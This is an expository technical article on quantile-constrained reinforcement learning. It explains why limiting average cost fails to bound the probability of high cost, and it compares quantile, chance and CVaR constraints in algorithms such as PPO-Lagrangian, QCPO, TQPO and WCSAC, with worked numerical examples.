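# Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning: Limiting the Probability of High Cost

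## Cost distributions, quantiles and constrained policy learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that is higher the better the action served the task. Over many attempts the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Because this doesn't prevent the agent from causing damage, safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures damage or danger, and sets a limit on it.

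Total cost varies from one attempt to the next, so a constraint must limit some feature of its distribution. Most methods limit the average. Quantile-constrained reinforcement learning limits a high quantile, such as the level that the total cost stays under in 95 attempts out of 100, and so limits how often the cost is too high. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) presented the first algorithm for this constraint, Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO). *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) later introduced Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO). Both algorithms start from the standard methods for limiting average cost.

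### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), a nonnegative cost function c(s, a), a cost limit d, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience.

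A policy π(a | s; θ) is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here a neural network computes these probabilities, and θ stands for its parameters. Running the policy from a starting state s₀ produces an episode s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with two totals:

R = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)  and  C = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ).

R is the return and C is the cumulative cost. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost incurred 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Some papers use fixed-length episodes and set γ to 1. Both R and C are random because the policy samples its actions and the environment may respond randomly, so a policy has a distribution of cumulative costs.

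The meaning of c and d depends on the task. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, where the cost c is the energy the car uses and the limit d is the charge in its battery. The sum of the costs has to stay below d until the car reaches a charging station. Jung and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated robot tasks in which the cost is 1 at each step where the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. An episode in these tasks lasts 1,000 steps, and d is 15.

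The conventional problem is to choose θ to maximize the expected return E[R] subject to the expected-cost constraint E[C] ≤ d. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and lists this one among the most popular. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise found that most methods for CMDPs use cumulative cost.

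### Policy gradients and PPO

How can an agent improve θ without knowing the transition probabilities? Let G be any number that one can compute from a finished episode τ, such as its return or its cumulative cost. The probability of the episode is a product: the probability η(s₀) of the starting state, times π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) for each step. Write p(τ; θ) for this product and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p,

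∇E[G] = Σ G(τ) ∇p(τ; θ) = Σ G(τ) p(τ; θ) ∇log p(τ; θ) = E[G · ∇log p(τ; θ)],

where the sums run over all episodes. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and of the terms in that sum only those of the policy depend on θ. The starting and transition probabilities drop out:

∇E[G] = E[G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)].

This is the policy gradient in its log-probability form. The agent runs a batch of episodes, computes the bracketed expression for each and averages the results. Each term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action aₜ more likely, so actions from episodes with a large G gain probability relative to the others. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the formula for any bounded function of the trajectory, given that the policy is smooth in θ, and trace it to the likelihood-ratio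 method that Glynn described in 1990. G therefore need not be a sum over steps. If G is 1 when C exceeds d and 0 otherwise, E[G] is the violation probability.

Estimates of this kind are noisy. One can subtract from G any baseline that depends only on what happened before the action, which leaves the expectation unchanged and can reduce the noise a good deal. In practice a second neural network learns the value V(s), the expected return from state s onward, and the algorithm weights each action by its advantage,

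A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s),

the amount by which the action does better than the policy's average from that state.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the method underneath both QCPO and TQPO. A policy gradient is strictly valid only at the policy that generated the episodes, so a plain method takes one step per batch and throws the batch away. PPO takes several steps on the same batch and limits how far they can carry the policy. For each sampled action it forms the ratio ρ = π(a | s; θ) / π(a | s; θ_old) of the new probability to the old, and it maximises the average of

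min{ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1−κ, 1+κ) · A},

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two ends of the interval. Take κ = 0.1, the value that Jung and colleagues used. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.1; beyond that the objective is flat and the gradient vanishes. For an action with a negative advantage the same happens once ρ has fallen to 0.9. The minimum is there for the opposite case, in which an update has made a bad action more likely: the gradient then stays in force and the next step can correct the error. Jung and colleagues collect 12,000 steps of experience at a time and update eight times on each batch.

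### The penalty weight

Gradient ascent on the return takes no notice of a limit on cost. The most common remedy is the Lagrangian, which subtracts from the return a charge for exceeding the limit:

L(θ, λ) = E[R] − λ (E[C] − d),  λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the penalty weight, the price in units of reward of one unit of expected cost. Training seeks the minimum over λ of the maximum over θ. A fixed λ would make this an ordinary problem with a modified reward, but nobody knows the right price in advance. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed weight trades reward against safety without, in general, giving the solution of the constrained problem: a large weight favours caution and a small one favours reward. The algorithm therefore adjusts λ as it goes, in alternation with θ:

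1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of episodes.
2. Update θ by PPO, weighting each action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. The cost advantage has the same formula as A above, with c in place of r and expected future cost in place of V.
3. Update the weight by λ ← max{λ + η (E[C] − d), 0}, with the batch average in place of E[C] and a small step size η.

With η = 0.1 and d = 15, an average cost of 25 raises λ by 1, and the next policy update weighs cost more heavily. An average of 12 lowers λ by 0.3. λ can settle at zero, where the limit does not bind, or at a positive value, where the average cost equals d.

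PPO with a penalty weight on expected cost is called PPO-Lagrangian, or PPO-Lag, and is the usual comparison method in this literature. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, calls the Lagrangian approach the most commonly used in constrained reinforcement learning and names PPO-Lagrangian among its baseline algorithms. Other approaches include projecting each update back into the set of permitted policies.

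When the limit binds, PPO-Lag settles on a policy for which the mean of C is d, so a good part of the distribution of C usually lies above d. If the distribution is symmetric and continuous, half of all episodes exceed the limit. In the experiments of Jung and colleagues, about a third did.

### Quantiles and the violation probability

The violation probability is Pr(C > d), which Jung and colleagues, borrowing a term from telecommunications, call the outage probability. A designer who wants to keep it at or below some ε, say 0.05, can write the requirement as a condition on a quantile. For u between 0 and 1, the u-quantile of C is

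q(u) = the smallest x for which Pr(C ≤ x) ≥ u.

A smallest such x exists because Pr(C ≤ x), as a function of x, is continuous from the right. The quantile constraint is q(1−ε) ≤ d, and it is the same condition as Pr(C > d) ≤ ε. The proof takes two lines:

- If q(1−ε) ≤ d, then Pr(C ≤ d) ≥ Pr(C ≤ q(1−ε)) ≥ 1−ε, and so Pr(C > d) ≤ ε.
- If Pr(C > d) ≤ ε, then Pr(C ≤ d) ≥ 1−ε, so d is one of the x in the definition, and the smallest of them, q(1−ε), is at most d.

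The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the cost distribution, so it holds for costs that take only a few values as well as for continuous ones.

The two conditions allow exactly the same policies but measure violations on different scales. Suppose ε is 0.05, d is 15, and a policy has a cost of 50 in a fifth of its episodes and zero in the rest. Its violation probability is 0.15 too high, and its 0.95-quantile is 35 too high. A Lagrangian multiplies the penalty weight by one of these gaps, so training can go quite differently depending on which condition is used.

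### Why the mean is a poor proxy

Policy A, the policy just described, has a cost of 0 with probability 0.8 and 50 with probability 0.2. Policy B always has a cost of 14. The limit is 15.

Policy A has a mean cost of 10, a violation probability of 20% and a 0.95-quantile of 50. It easily satisfies the expected-cost constraint but fails the quantile constraint at ε = 0.05. Policy B has a mean cost of 14, never exceeds the limit, and satisfies both constraints. The expected-cost constraint therefore allows a policy that exceeds the limit in one episode out of five. Mean cost also ranks A ahead of B, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about the limit. If the two policies earn the same reward, a Lagrangian with any positive penalty weight on mean cost gives A the higher score.

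The probability of breaking the limit can be far higher than 20%. A policy that costs 15.1 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise has a mean just under 15, so it satisfies the expected-cost constraint while breaking the limit in 99% of episodes. Chen and colleagues similarly observe that when safety means staying inside a safe region, a policy can leave the region in every trajectory and still satisfy a constraint on cumulative cost, as long as the average amount of violation is small enough. They add that even one collision is unacceptable for a self-driving car.

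Conversely, a policy that costs 0 with probability 0.96 and 500 with probability 0.04 meets the quantile constraint at ε = 0.05 but fails the expected-cost constraint because its mean cost is 20, so neither constraint implies the other. The quantile constraint does not limit how large the rare violations are, so some researchers prefer to limit CVaR, the average cost in the worst ε share of outcomes.

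Jung and colleagues illustrate the same point with a driving task in which a car can reach its goal by two paths. Path 1 has the lower average cumulative cost, but its cost distribution has a long right tail. Path 2 has a higher average cost with less spread. A cost above 10 is more likely on path 1. An agent that judges the paths by expected cost takes path 1, even though it should take path 2 if a cost above 10 represents a catastrophe.

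### Lowering the limit on the mean

If the mean cost has to stay well below the level that matters, why not require a lower mean?

In the examples above, modestly lowering the limit on the mean makes matters worse. Lowering it from 15 to 12 excludes policy B, which never does any harm, but still admits policy A, which is excluded only when the limit drops below 10. No limit on the mean can admit B and exclude A, because B has the higher mean. The same is true of the two paths in the driving task.

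A large enough reduction does give a guarantee, by way of Markov's inequality. The cost C is never negative, so C is at least d in every episode where it reaches d and at least 0 in every other. Taking expectations gives E[C] ≥ d · Pr(C ≥ d), and therefore

Pr(C > d) ≤ Pr(C ≥ d) ≤ E[C] / d.

For the right-hand side to be at most 0.05 with d = 15, the mean must be at most 0.75, a twentieth of the original limit. For ε = 0.01, it must be at most 0.15. In the robot tasks, where each step of contact with an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, a designer who would accept up to 15 such steps per episode would have to require an average of less than one. This rules out most useful behaviour, including every policy that, like B, stays consistently just below the limit.

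Without more knowledge of the distribution, a limit on the mean even slightly above 0.75 loses the guarantee. For example, a policy whose cost is 15.01 with probability 0.051 and zero otherwise has a mean of about 0.77 and a violation probability of 5.1%. To learn more about the distribution, an engineer could train PPO-Lag at several limits on the mean, measure the violation rate each time and keep the highest limit that brings the rate down to 5%. This is reasonable and may work for a single task. But the search requires a new training run for each limit, and the result applies to only one task and one ε, because the relation between mean and tail changes with the policy. Among policies with the same mean and the same reward, the training still does not favor the one with the thinner tail.

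Chen and colleagues worked out how much reward can be lost by constraining the mean instead of the probability when safety means staying inside a safe region. Let N be the number of steps that an episode spends outside the region. Requiring E[N] ≤ δ guarantees that the agent leaves the region in at most a share δ of episodes, by Markov's inequality again, with a threshold of one step. The converse is false, because a policy that leaves the region for ten steps in 4% of episodes meets a 5% limit on the probability, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4, eight times the permitted 0.05. The best reward under the constraint on the mean is therefore equal to or lower than the best reward under the constraint on the probability.

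The difference between the two rewards is at most λ* · δ · T/(T+1), where T+1 is the number of steps in the episode and λ* is the optimal penalty weight of the problem with the constraint on the mean. Here λ* applies to the constraint expressed as a share of safe steps, and the bound assumes that the network can represent any policy. If safety is easy to achieve, λ* is small and constraining the mean loses little reward. The bound allows a large loss when safety is hard to achieve, but does not show that one occurs. A stricter δ shrinks the bound unless λ* grows enough to offset it.

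### Why the expected-cost constraint is standard

Given these defects, the popularity of the expected-cost constraint needs explaining. In some applications the mean really is the quantity of interest: the operator of a large fleet who pays for fuel cares about the total over many trips, and the average settles that. The more general reason is mathematical convenience. The expected return and the expected cost are both expectations of sums over steps, so with a common discount factor

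E[R] − λ E[C] = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ))].

For a given penalty weight λ, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one with reward r − λc at each step, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can handle. Wachi and colleagues say the formulation is popular partly because the constraint resembles the reward, and note that this has allowed researchers to prove optimality or safety guarantees for several algorithms. Li and colleagues also attribute its popularity to this resemblance, since the gradients of the constraint and the objective come from the same calculation.

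Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, wanted the agent to stay in a safe set with high probability. They saw no straightforward way to optimise a policy under that constraint, so they replaced it with a cumulative one that standard policy gradients could handle. Chen and colleagues later gave an explicit gradient for the probability itself. Mestres and colleagues treat this gradient as one case of the log-probability formula, with G equal to 1 if the episode was safe and 0 otherwise, but in 2026 they still describe the expected cumulative cost as a common approach.

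A quantile is harder to handle than either because it is not the expectation of any fixed function of the episode and does not add up over steps. If two independent steps each cost 10 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise, the mean cost is 0.4 per step and 0.8 in total. The 0.95-quantile of each step's cost is 0, since each step costs nothing with probability 0.96. But the probability that both cost nothing is only 0.9216, so the 0.95-quantile of the total is 10. The advantages used in PPO depend on a recursion in which the expected cost from a state equals the expected cost of the next step plus γ times the expected cost from the state after it. Quantiles do not satisfy such a recursion, so if q(1−ε) replaces E[C] in the Lagrangian, the standard method cannot compute the gradient of that term.

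## Probability limits and tail averages as constraints

Limits on the probability of a bad outcome are much older than QCPO. Filar, Krass and Ross published percentile criteria for Markov decision processes in 1995. They looked for a policy whose long-run average reward reaches a given target with at least a given probability. With cost in place of reward and an upper limit in place of the target, this is a limit on the violation probability. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* treats the extreme case, in which the long-run average cost must stay below its limit with probability one. For some classes of problem this requirement is equivalent to the usual limit on expected average cost, but in many others the two lead to different optimal policies.

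"Percentile" has a second use in this literature. Delage and Mannor (2010) apply it to uncertainty about the model, where the designer has estimated the transition probabilities from data and wants a policy that performs well under most of the models the data allow. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this problem is NP-hard for general forms of uncertainty. Chen and Bowling therefore proposed in 2012 to average over many percentiles instead of fixing one. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is such an average, because it weights every quantile above the (1−ε)-quantile equally. The hardness result concerns uncertain models, but researchers also found the tail average easier to work with than a single quantile when costs are random and the environment is fixed.

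### CVaR as a minimum over an expectation

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) gave policy-gradient algorithms for problems with a limit on CVaR and for problems with a limit on the violation probability. They call the second kind of limit a chance constraint. Earlier methods solved such problems exactly and worked only on small ones.

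For CVaR they rely on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. Write (x)⁺ for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR(C) = min over ν of H(ν),  where H(ν) = ν + (1/ε) · E[(C − ν)⁺].

When ν rises slightly, the first term of H grows by the same amount, while (C − ν)⁺ shrinks by that amount in every episode that costs more than ν. The slope of H is therefore 1 − Pr(C > ν)/ε. It is negative when more than a fraction ε of episodes cost more than ν and positive when fewer do, so H reaches its minimum at the (1−ε)-quantile. There, the second term is the average excess over the quantile in the worst ε fraction of episodes, and adding the quantile gives the average cost of those episodes.

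The earlier policy costs 0 with probability 0.96 and 500 with probability 0.04. At ε = 0.05, its 0.95-quantile is 0 and E[(C − 0)⁺] is 20, so its CVaR is 20/0.05 = 400. This is the mean cost of the worst 5% of outcomes, which consist of the 4% that cost 500 and a further 1% that cost nothing. Some papers define CVaR as the mean of C given that C is at least the quantile. That definition gives the same number for continuous costs, but here it would give 20, since every episode costs at least 0.

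The formula made CVaR easy to optimise because, for a fixed ν, (C − ν)⁺ is a number that one can compute from a finished episode. It can take the place of G in the log-probability formula of the policy gradient. The algorithm doesn't need the exact minimiser either. H(ν) is never below CVaR, so any ν with H(ν) ≤ d is proof that the policy satisfies the constraint, and the search can adjust θ and ν together. At the minimum the slope in ν is zero, which means that the small shift of the minimiser caused by a change in θ has no first-order effect. Under mild smoothness conditions, then,

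∇CVaR(C) = (1/ε) · E[(C − ν)⁺ · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)],  with ν at the quantile.

The quantile is the value of ν that minimizes H, and CVaR is the minimum value of H. When θ changes, how far the minimizer moves depends on the curvature of H there, which is f(ν)/ε, where f is the probability density of C. The gradient of the quantile therefore has the density at the quantile in its denominator, and an algorithm that follows this gradient has to estimate the density or find a way to avoid estimating it. The gradient of CVaR does not require this density.

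### Updates from whole trajectories

Chow and colleagues' first algorithm works with complete episodes. They minimise an expected cost. When the goal is to maximise a return instead, one iteration runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record the return Rⱼ and the cumulative cost Cⱼ of each.
2. Move ν towards the quantile: ν ← ν − η₁ λ (1 − p/ε), where p is the share of episodes with Cⱼ ≥ ν.
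3. Update θ by a policy-gradient step of size η₂ in which episode j has the weight Rⱼ − (λ/ε)(Cⱼ − ν)⁺.
4. Update the penalty weight: λ ← λ + η₃ (ν − d + the average of (Cⱼ − ν)⁺/ε).

With ε = 0.05, if 8% of the episodes reach ν, the bracket in step 2 is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and ν rises. If only 3% do, the bracket is 0.4 and ν falls. The algorithm keeps all three variables within fixed bounds. If λ settles at its upper bound, the algorithm doubles that bound and continues. The step sizes shrink at different rates, so in the long run ν adapts fastest, θ more slowly and λ slowest. Policy updates then use a nearly correct quantile, and updates to λ use a policy that has nearly adapted to the current λ.

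The version for the chance constraint is simpler because the threshold is d itself, which removes ν. The weight of an episode is Rⱼ − λ if Cⱼ ≥ d and Rⱼ otherwise, and λ rises by η₃ times the difference between the observed violation rate and ε. This is also an ordinary policy gradient and requires no density estimate. Its drawback is that the penalty does not depend on how far an episode exceeds the limit, so episodes with costs of 16 and 1,000 are penalized equally. Early in training, every episode may exceed the limit, and the cost term then adds only noise to the gradient.

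Both versions learn slowly. θ changes only once per batch of N complete episodes. Every action in an episode has the same weight, whether or not it contributed to the cost, and the noise in the gradient grows with the length of the episode. Under the CVaR constraint, the cost term is also zero outside the worst ε share of episodes. Jung and colleagues collect batches of 12,000 steps for QCPO, or 12 episodes of 1,000 steps. At ε = 0.05, more than half of such batches (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54) would contain no episode from the worst 5%. Chow and colleagues set N to 500,000 in their first experiment, where an episode lasts at most 20 steps. In a robot task with episodes of 1,000 steps, the same N would require 500 million steps per batch.

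### Accumulated cost as part of the state

A second family of algorithms in the same paper updates the policy after each step. These updates require a value function, which requires a total that adds up step by step. Neither (C − ν)⁺ nor the event C ≥ d adds up this way, because the effect of the next unit of cost depends on how much cost the agent has already accumulated.

Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 15 reaches a junction, where it can take a short route that costs 5 or a long route that costs nothing but earns less reward. If the robot has already accumulated a cost of 5, the short route keeps it within the limit, but if it has accumulated 12, the short route takes it over. A policy based only on the robot's position must choose between the routes with the same probabilities in both cases. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that, for CVaR, some optimal policy depends only on the time,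 the current state and the discounted cost accumulated so far.

Chow and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget, b, to the state. It starts at ν and is updated after each step by b ← (b − c)/γ, where dividing by γ expresses the remainder in the units of the next step. When the episode ends, the agent incurs a final penalty of λ(−b)⁺/ε. Discounted back to the start, this penalty equals λ(C − ν)⁺/ε, the cost term of the Lagrangian. For a chance constraint without discounting, b starts at d and the final penalty is λ if b is zero or less. In the enlarged process, the objective is an ordinary sum over steps, so the usual recursion for value functions holds, and a critic, the part of the algorithm that learns the value function, can evaluate each action separately.

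The two constraints create different incentives once the cost exceeds the limit. If the robot reaches the junction with an accumulated cost of 20, it has already broken the limit of 15. A further cost of 5 doesn't affect the chance constraint, so the short way becomes the better choice. Under the CVaR constraint, every additional unit of cost above ν still increases the penalty.

The enlarged state doesn't remove all delay, because the penalty arrives only at the end of the episode. One of the two CVaR algorithms updates all its parameters at each step and estimates the slope in ν from the critic's values slightly above and below ν. The other updates θ at each step but adjusts ν at the end of the episode. For the chance constraint, even the algorithm with a critic updates its parameters only once per episode.

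Chow and colleagues tested the methods on a buyer who must decide when to accept a price that at each step doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. The limit on the total discounted cost was 3, at ε = 0.05. Without a constraint, the trajectory-based method reached a mean cost of 1.18 and a CVaR of 4.46. With the CVaR constraint, the mean rose and the CVaR fell, both to 2.00. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap between this CVaR and the limit to local optima.

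Among the algorithms with a critic, the chance-constrained one kept the 0.95-quantile at 2.3, within the limit of 3, but its CVaR was 4.0, as expected when a constraint ignores the size of violations. Its mean cost was also worse, at 1.82 against 1.33 for the step-by-step CVaR algorithm. The CVaR algorithm's policy had a 0.95-quantile of 1.28, so it satisfied the chance constraint too. The chance-constrained algorithm's higher mean cost therefore came from its search failing to find a policy at least that good, rather than from the constraint.

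A second experiment shows that protecting the tail can reduce expected performance. In an advertising simulator trained on data from a company's website, the aim was to maximise clicks over 15 visits while keeping the average of the worst 5% of outcomes at 0.12 or more. The trajectory-based method raised that average from 0.037 to 0.126, but expected clicks fell by about a quarter, from 0.396 to 0.287. With a critic, expected clicks fell by more than half, from 0.581 to 0.253.

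### WCSAC and the Gaussian assumption

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) brought a CVaR constraint to deep reinforcement learning with Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (*WCSAC*), which many later papers, including the one on QCPO, use as a baseline. WCSAC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns from each stored past step many times and favours policies with some randomness. It adds a safety critic for the distribution of future cost, and raises or lowers the penalty weight based on the CVaR of that distribution instead of its mean.

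To obtain a distribution cheaply, the safety critic learns only a mean and a variance for each state and action and treats the future cost as Gaussian. Both quantities follow a recursion from one step to the next, which a quantile does not. If μ′ and v′ are the mean and variance at the next state and action, then

μ = c + γ E[μ′]  and  v = c² + 2γc E[μ′] + γ² E[v′ + (μ′)²] − μ².

The CVaR of a Gaussian has a closed form, which Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write as

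CVaR = μ + k√v,  k = φ(Φ⁻¹(1−ε))/ε,

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor k is about 1.75 for ε = 0.1 and 2.06 for ε = 0.05. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which used a Gaussian critic before WCSAC, gives speed as the reason, since the algorithm computes a CVaR for every stored step in every update. The paper concedes that a Gaussian has a single peak and a light tail. Its defence is that a collision sets a bound on the loss in its driving tasks, and that the Gaussian describes only what follows one particular action in one particular state.

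The Gaussian formula can underestimate CVaR by nearly half. If a policy's cost is 14 with probability 0.95 and 1,000 with probability 0.05, its mean is 63.3 and its standard deviation is about 215. At ε = 0.05 the formula gives a CVaR of about 507, but the true value is 1,000. No distribution with this mean and standard deviation has a higher CVaR, so this is the largest possible underestimate for those values. The fitted Gaussian also places 38% of its probability below zero, although costs cannot be negative. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. A policy whose cost is 0 or 20 with equal probability has a CVaR of 20, but the formula gives 30.6, so a limit of 25 would exclude the policy even though its cost never exceeds 20.

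More data does not fix this error, which can remain even when the critic has learned the mean and variance perfectly. The formula underestimates most when accidents are rare and severe, and such accidents are the usual reason for constraining a tail.

Tetteh and Fleming tested a Gaussian WCSAC on four simulated walking and running robots, where each step above a speed threshold costs 1 and the limit is 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They measured the average cost of the worst ten episodes out of 100. It was within the limit for two robots, at 0 and 4.5, but was 34 for the third and 180 for the fourth, the one-legged Hopper. The Gaussian alone may not explain the failure on Hopper, because their implementation held the penalty weight at 5, whereas the original adapts it. Their own algorithm, with a weight of 30, had an average of 1.0 on Hopper, and 0.5 when they replaced CVaR in its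 policy update with the mean.

The safety critic's estimate also differs from the cost the designer wants to limit, because the critic predicts discounted cost from the present step onward. With γ = 0.99, a steady cost of 0.1 per step adds up to 100 over a 1,000-step episode, but its discounted sum is only about 10. The prediction excludes cost from earlier in the episode, which Chow and colleagues track in the state.

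### Quantile critics and later CVaR methods

Quantile regression removes the need to assume a Gaussian distribution. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compares a Gaussian critic with a quantile critic, which has one output per quantile for each state and action. To train the output for level u, the algorithm multiplies the error by u if the prediction was too low and by 1−u if it was too high. At u = 0.95, a prediction that is too low is penalised nineteen times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, and the average penalty is smallest when the output equals the 0.95-quantile. CVaR is then the average of the highest outputs, whatever the shape of the distribution. Yang and colleagues write that the Gaussian critic is simple but "may underestimate the safety cost", while the quantile critic leads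 to more conservative behaviour and did very well in their more complex environments.

Researchers sometimes use WCSAC with little risk aversion. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compares its own method with WCSAC at a risk level of 0.9, because that setting had given the best reward and cost. CVaR at that level is the average of the worst 90% of outcomes, so the setting is nearly risk-neutral. Caution also hampers learning, because an agent that avoids every action with an uncertain cost never finds out which of them are safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends WCSAC with a separate policy for collecting data. This policy shifts actions towards those with a high reward under an optimistic estimate. Where even an optimistic estimate of CVaR exceeds the limit, it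 also shifts them towards lower cost.

That method places no limit on the cost incurred while collecting data. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q to control this cost. When the predicted mean cost is within the limit, the exploring agent shifts its action in the direction that raises reward. When it is above the limit, the algorithm combines the reward and cost gradients and removes any component that would lower the reward or raise the cost. It then shortens the shift so that the predicted mean cost doesn't cross the limit, or crosses it as little as possible. COX-Q estimates cost by pooling the quantiles from several critics and discarding the lowest, because this kind of training tends to underestimate cost. The optimistic cost estimate uses CVaR, an average over the upper quantiles, but the stated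 constraint is still on expected cost. COX-Q therefore uses CVaR for estimation and exploration and doesn't guarantee a limit on the tail. Li, Kooij and Spaan report high sample efficiency and controlled costs during data collection on robot and driving tasks. They also warn that this control fails when the critics are inaccurate, especially early in training.

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty instead of a constraint. It adds the penalty, based on the CVaR of observed violation costs, to the loss of a quantile critic, and a fixed number between 0 and 1 sets the relative weight of the two. It estimates the CVaR with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each observed cost and treats the sum of the bumps as the density. Unlike a Gaussian,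 this density can have several peaks, but it ends soon after the largest cost in the sample, so accidents that the sample missed have practically no weight. In simulations of a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, the method reached the goal more often and collided less than risk-neutral versions. Because the weight is fixed, however, the designer has to find a value that yields an acceptable tail by trial and error.

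### Coherence

One argument for CVaR comes from finance. In 1999 Artzner and co-authors listed properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure coherent if it has them all:

- A position that costs at least as much in every outcome has at least as much risk (monotonicity).
- Adding a fixed amount to the cost adds that amount to the risk (translation invariance).
- Doubling all costs doubles the risk, and likewise for any positive factor (positive homogeneity).
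- The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks (subadditivity).

The quantile has the first three properties but is not subadditive. In the example of two independent steps that each cost 10 with probability 0.04, the 0.95-quantile is 0 for each step but 10 for the total. Similarly, two departments of a bank could each report no risk at this level while the bank as a whole has some.

CVaR passes the same test. Each step has a CVaR of 0.04 · 10/0.05 = 8, and the total has a CVaR of 10.32, less than 16. The general proof follows from the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For any costs X and Y and any numbers ν₁ and ν₂,

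(X + Y − ν₁ − ν₂)⁺ ≤ (X − ν₁)⁺ + (Y − ν₂)⁺.

We take expectations, divide by ε and add ν₁ + ν₂ to both sides. When ν₁ and ν₂ minimize the right-hand side, it equals CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y), and the left-hand side is at least CVaR(X + Y).

This matters in reinforcement learning when a designer divides a budget, for instance between two robots or two stages of a journey. If the CVaRs of the parts add up to no more than d, the CVaR of the whole is within d. With quantiles, if each part exceeds its share of the budget with probability at most ε, the designer can only guarantee that the total exceeds d with probability at most 2ε. The quantile's lack of subadditivity does no direct harm when one policy has a single limit on its total cost, because there are no separate risks to add up. Coherence also does not make training a convex problem. CVaR is a convex function of the cost, but the distribution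 of the cost generally does not depend on a neural network's parameters in a convex way.

### How often or how much

A stronger argument for CVaR is that a quantile constraint does not limit how severe the violations are. The policy that costs 14 or 1,000 satisfies the quantile constraint at d = 15 and ε = 0.05, since its 0.95-quantile is 14. It would fail a CVaR constraint and, with its mean of 63.3, even the ordinary constraint on expected cost. If the rare cost were 16 instead of 1,000, the quantile and the violation probability would be the same, so the quantile constraint does not favor the milder policy during training. This is a serious defect when cost measures damage that somebody has to bear.

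In other tasks, exceeding the limit means failure, and exceeding it by more is no worse. The electric car that has to reach a charging station, for example, fails if its battery runs out on the way. Chow and colleagues consider a quantile particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision with an obstacle. A designer willing to accept failure in 5% of trips can use that number directly in a quantile constraint.

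A CVaR constraint with the same ε and d also keeps the violation probability at or below ε, because CVaR is never below the (1−ε)-quantile. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) derives a bound on this probability by assuming a particular shape for the tail, but the bound of ε needs no such assumption. The CVaR constraint is usually much stricter than this bound. Suppose a policy costs nothing except for an accident of cost M, above d, that happens with probability p of at most ε. Its CVaR is pM/ε, so the constraint requires p ≤ εd/M. For d = 15 and ε = 0.05, an accident that costs 50 may happen in at most 1.5% of episodes, and one that costs 1,000 in at most 0.075%. The second limit is 67 times as strict as the 5% the designer meant to allow. Every policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the quantile constraint, so the best attainable reward under CVaR is equal to or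 lower than under the quantile constraint.

Raising the CVaR limit to compensate reintroduces the problem with limiting the mean. A limit of 50 would again allow a policy that has an accident of cost 50 in 4% of episodes, but it would also allow one that incurs a cost of 50 in every episode.

The two quantities also differ in the data they require. In a sample of 100 episodes with ε = 0.05, the CVaR estimate is the average of the five worst costs. If one of the five is 1,000 instead of 20, the estimate rises by 196, while the estimated 0.95-quantile doesn't change. The quantile is steadier because it doesn't depend on how far costs exceed it, but a designer worried about severity would want that information. CVaR requires a credible figure for the cost of a disaster, which may not exist if the cost function is a rough proxy.

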